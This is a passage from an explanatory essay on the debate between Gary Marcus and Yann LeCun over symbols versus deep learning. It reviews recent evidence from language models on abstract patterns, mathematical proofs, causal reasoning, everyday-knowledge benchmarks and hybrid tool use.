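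Some of Hinton's forecasts had been too optimistic about deep learning. In 2016 he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus noted in 2022 that no radiologist had been replaced. In 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, but in November 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that deep learning would be able to do everything. The two statements are compatible if he expected new ways of training neural networks, without a return to symbolic methods.

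LeCun moved closer to Marcus, at least in what he said about existing systems. Later in 2022 he told ZDNet that the field was aiming for the moon and that there was "no way this ladder is going to get us there". This was a stronger claim than Marcus's in 2012, that a better ladder would not *necessarily* reach the moon. LeCun added that current deep learning was probably necessary but not sufficient, and that machines still had less common sense than a cat.

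Marcus, furious, set LeCun's remarks beside his own earlier ones and complained that LeCun had dismissed the 2018 paper as "mostly wrong" and was now repeating its arguments without credit. He did not allege plagiarism, and thought LeCun had probably reached these conclusions independently. LeCun had told ZDNet that Marcus was a psychologist who had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus pointed to several, and ZDNet published a correction.

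Marcus has a good case that he used the ladder metaphor before LeCun, but a weaker one that he had the ideas first. LeCun had publicly named reasoning as a major unsolved problem in 2014, after the essay but well before the 2018 paper. Some of the parallels are also weak evidence of borrowing, such as their shared wish for machines to have common sense. Jürgen Schmidhuber had an earlier claim to the plan LeCun was now proposing, having tried to build something similar in the 1990s.

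### Learned world models or explicit symbols

LeCun's plan centred on a world model, a part of the system that learns to predict how a situation will develop. Marcus had also called for internal models of the world, but the two proposals differ in what those models are made of.

The systems LeCun and Marcus favour would differ in how they keep a robot from spilling a cup of coffee. In LeCun's kind of system, one network turns the scene into a long list of numbers, and a second predicts how those numbers would change if the robot pushed the cup. The robot compares the predictions for several actions and picks the best. No part of the system has to correspond neatly to "cup" or "liquid". In Marcus's kind, a network may still recognise the cup, but the system then records explicitly that this object contains a liquid and applies a rule such as "if x contains a liquid and x tips over, the liquid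 leaves x". The rule covers any x, including a container the robot has never seen.

The learned model needs no handwritten rules, but its predictions may fail in situations unlike its training. The explicit model can apply its rules anywhere, but somebody or something must supply them, and they are useless if the system misidentifies its input. Early symbolic AI struggled both with supplying rules and with identifying input.

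LeCun no longer rejects symbols outright. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone working in deep learning agreed that symbol manipulation was necessary for human-like AI. Marcus, citing the 2015 review, called this a reversal of decades of hostility to symbols. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of the ability to manipulate symbols must be built in and how much a network can learn.

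LeCun's view on how much of intelligence is learned has been stable. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes an interview he gave the Financial Times in January 2026, when he left Meta to launch a start-up. The interview covered the limits of large language models, so he still doubted that existing methods were enough. He recalled reading, as a student in the 1980s, a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that people have an inborn capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought they learn most of it. LeCun decided that Chomsky had to be wrong, because "Intelligence really is about learning".

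Marcus is on the other side of that debate. His 2018 paper recommended studying the innate machinery of the human mind for ideas that could be used in AI. Yet LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, also has innate machinery, because it is built to use the same weights across an image. Marcus has praised the convolutional network for years and would like AI to have innate machinery for variables too.

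## The four doubts against the AI of 2025 and 2026

### Abstract ideas

Researchers have since found something like machinery for variables in a language model that wasn't designed to have it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on the ABA and ABB patterns of Marcus's infant study. Each problem gave two complete examples and the first two items of a third, all made of randomly chosen words or word fragments. For instance, after "cat lamp cat" and "ink road ink", "tree spoon" should continue with "tree". The model answered correctly 95 percent of the time. Because the words are arbitrary, associations between particular words can't supply the answer.

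Llama3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. It represents each word as a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between words. For the word at position i, a head computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

Here qᵢ, kⱼ and vⱼ are shorter lists that the head calculates from the words at positions i and j, using weights set by training. If qᵢ and kⱼ match well, aᵢⱼ is large and the head copies mostly vⱼ. (The formula leaves out a scaling factor.)

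Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head that work in sequence. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" match the second "cat" with the first. They mainly copy the position of the first "cat" rather than the word, so the result amounts to "same as the first item", or A. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" gather these labels from the two complete examples and predict another A. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "tree". This last step is like looking up the value of a variable in a program.

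To check this account, the researchers compared problems in which the same word played different roles. "Cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat" both end in "cat", but "cat" is A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the heads' activity from an ABB problem into an ABA problem, the model's prediction shifted towards the ABB answer. As they switched these heads off, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left. Each of these tests used only 20 prompts. The labels also still carried some information about the particular words.

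The result partly supports Marcus. A network that solves his kind of problem does it with something close to variables, as he said a mind must. But the network acquired the mechanism through training, and he had wanted it built in. Marcus could reply that some of it was built in, because the product qᵢ·kⱼ compares any two words, and in 2001 he had argued that a detector with that ability already performs an operation over variables.

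In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested this possibility by training small networks from scratch on similar patterns. They mainly measured the flip rate, which is how often a network switches to the other rule's answer when the researchers replace its internal code for A with its code for B. A standard transformer reached 100 percent. A version that used a small trained network in place of the product qᵢ·kⱼ reached about 90 percent. The researchers then removed attention altogether, leaving a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers, the general type of network that had failed Marcus's tests in the 1990s. It reached 100 percent in all five runs.

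The transformer's flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It rose from near zero with 200 different training examples to 100 percent with 100,000. It also rose from zero with a vocabulary of 50 words to nearly 100 percent with 500 or more, although much longer training eventually raised it for the small vocabularies too.

One of Li and Webb's tests resembles Marcus's odd numbers. During training, some words appeared only as A and others only as B, and the researchers then swapped the two groups. Each word was now in a position it had never held in training, so the test lay outside the training space as Marcus defined it. With a vocabulary of 100 words, each used only as A or only as B in training, the networks failed. With 10,000 words, the multilayer perceptron made no mistakes.

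This weakens Marcus's claim considerably, but the network differed somewhat from his. It represented each word by the same list of 64 learned numbers wherever the word appeared, and used that list again at the output. Marcus's network had a separate unit for every digit and shared nothing between them. The new networks also needed a great many examples, while the infants listened for only two minutes, though they already had seven months of experience.

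### Logical inference

Unlike the networks of 2012, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore combine two statements, write down a third and use it later, which is one answer to Marcus's doubt about logic.

By July 2025, such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language within the contest's time limits.

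In October 2026, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately solved a much harder problem, by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as

(x or not y or z) and (not x or y or w) and …

can come out true for some choice of true and false for its variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that no method avoids exponential growth: for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). A blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with m clauses:

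(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c, and the hypothesis is false. But the factor shrinks very slowly, and with natural logarithms it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it is no faster than brute force on any formula a computer could store.

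That doesn't reduce its value as evidence about inference. The proof must show that the algorithm is correct for every formula and fast enough for all sufficiently large ones, which no collection of worked examples could do. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (words or word fragments) of output. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a proof checker that verifies each step by fixed rules. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

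Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the model solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. Mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so the failures are weak evidence about whether the model can reason.

A better-known case for doubt came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

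The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. A model that gets each move right with a probability of 99.9 percent would complete all 1,023 about 36 percent of the time (0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36). A collapse on long solutions may therefore reflect occasional slips rather than an inability to follow the rule. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest puzzles also hit limits on the length of the models' output. When he asked models for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, they wrote it correctly. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

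These replies don't explain why one of the models could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that took 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few such river crossings in training, and Marcus's argument predicts this kind of failure.

The proofs of 2026 make it hard to argue that reasoning models only appear to reason. But finding proofs is a different test from solving the puzzles, because a model can discard failed attempts at a proof, while a single wrong move ruins a puzzle solution. A model could be very good at finding proofs and still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand routine steps.

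### Causes

The evidence on causation is thinner, partly because good tests are hard to design. Language models have been trained on many statements that influenza causes fever, so a correct answer about influenza may be recall. A better test gives the model the causal links for a particular case and requires it to work out what follows from them.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave people and four language models cases in which two separate causes could produce the same effect, and asked how likely one event was given the others. GPT-4o and Claude often came closer than people to the answers that probability theory prescribes. The older GPT-3.5 often gave answers that made no sense. These results are evidence against the claim that deep learning has no way of representing causal relationships, but the prompt supplied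 the causal structure, and working that structure out from data is harder.

People are also a less reliable standard for causal reasoning than one might expect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared everyday reasoning in people and language models, found that people did so badly on the causal questions that the researchers reran the test with 70 more participants. The researchers also repeated the questions that participants had got wrong. The first and second answers were moderately consistent, so the mistakes were not just random. A model's wrong answer to a causal question is therefore weak evidence that it can't represent causes, since people, who certainly can, also give wrong answers.

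Coding agents can intervene, which the networks of 2012 could not. An agent can change one line of a program, run it again and check whether an error has gone. Small experiments of this kind separate causes from correlations. The network may still have learned only a routine for debugging. To investigate this, researchers could look inside the network, as Yang and colleagues did for variables, for a difference between problems that have the same correlations but opposite causal directions.

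### Everyday knowledge

Recent models make most of their elementary mistakes in visual perception, the kind of task for which Marcus praised deep learning in 2012. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

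Occasional slips could account for most of the drop from about 97 to 86 percent, since four independent tries with a 97 percent chance each would all succeed about 89 percent of the time. Weaker models did far worse, with gaps between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently that ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The questions also do not represent everyday life in general, because the researchers looked for ones on which a failure would be surprising.

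The visual questions are also quite different from labelling a photograph. One involves counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. A network that recognises mugs perfectly could still fail, because it must also keep each mug separate and check each one for steam. This is close to the distinction between individuals and kinds in *The Algebraic Mind*, so the errors partly support Marcus's view.

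The best models now have much less trouble with questions in text. SimpleBench has more than 200 of them, covering physical situations, social situations and tricks of wording. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7 percent. SimpleBench used to report that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but that claim is now crossed out. Nine people are a small sample, and a multiple-choice test can't cover everything people know about everyday objects such as cups. Still, the systems of 2012 could not have taken the test at all.

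### Deep learning alone or a hybrid?

Marcus accepts many of the recent successes but says they vindicate him, because the systems behind them are hybrids. In 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file that consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and concluded that the agent was neurosymbolic. He said the same of Google DeepMind's mathematical systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and of Code Interpreter, which lets a chatbot run programs. A year earlier, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he had also counted the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as a hybrid, because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers when rewarding it.

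A code interpreter does part of the work while the system solves a problem, for example by multiplying two large numbers exactly. R1's rules shaped its training, but the finished network can answer without them. The file in Claude Code is the least convincing example of a hybrid. Ordinary software surrounds every neural network, including the Toronto network of 2012, which needed a program to load its pictures. If such software made a system a hybrid, Marcus would have had no pure deep learning to criticise in 2012.

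In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus counts as symbolic any system that explicitly specifies variables and operations over them, such as an algorithm, an equation or computer code. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". This breadth makes hybrids easier to find but makes finding one less informative.

Critics reply that the network does the reasoning and the tools are outside it. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter wrote that he used Python too and did not consider himself symbolic. Another accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that language models are the wrong approach to the much weaker one that they benefit from running code. The accusation is only partly fair, since the 2012 essay already asked for additions to deep learning, not its replacement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning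 by trial and error, said in a Nature interview carried by Scientific American that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts "is probably a mistake". His objection to symbols that people design doesn't obviously apply to a network that learns when to run a program.

Llama3 completed its patterns without tools, and OpenAI reported that its 2025 Olympiad model also worked without tools or internet access. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, with help from formal symbolic systems that included Lean. The later models did better without such systems, although they also benefited from a year of other improvements.

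Other results clearly involved tools. When Anthropic had a research version of Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis, the model first tried 650 ideas without success. In a second session it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks. It found a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis. The programs may have mattered a great deal because they could rule out bad ideas quickly and exactly.

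Several of the most impressive proofs fall in between, because it is unclear whether the model used tools. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in the plane, without special training for mathematics or a system for searching through proof strategies. That rules out a design like AlphaProof's, but a general-purpose model may still run code. In its statement on the origin of its 3-SAT algorithm, Anthropic likewise does not mention whether the model had tools. The algorithm's proof exists in Lean, but Lean may have been used only to check the finished proof, not to help find it.

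Formal checking can even be the harder part. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) that some of OpenAI's October proofs had arrived without Lean versions. He explained that some facts too obvious to mention on paper, such as a simple calculation running in a reasonable time, can be very complicated to formalise. In 2022 he suggested combining machine learning with symbolic mathematical tools, because networks seemed unable to learn even simple arithmetic. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves.

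We would learn more from a controlled comparison than from these scattered cases. Researchers could give one trained network a set of new problems, with the same amount of computation each time, and let it work first with no tools, then with code execution and then with a proof checker. They could also train a second network without rule-based rewards, to measure how much R1's kind of training contributes. If most of the ability remained without the tools and without those rewards, the critics would be right that the network does the reasoning, but if it largely disappeared, Marcus would have good evidence that the symbolic parts are essential.

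The comparison would have to treat whatever happens inside the network as deep learning. Otherwise, Marcus could point to attention heads like those in Llama3 and call even a network with no tools a hybrid, and no result could count against him.
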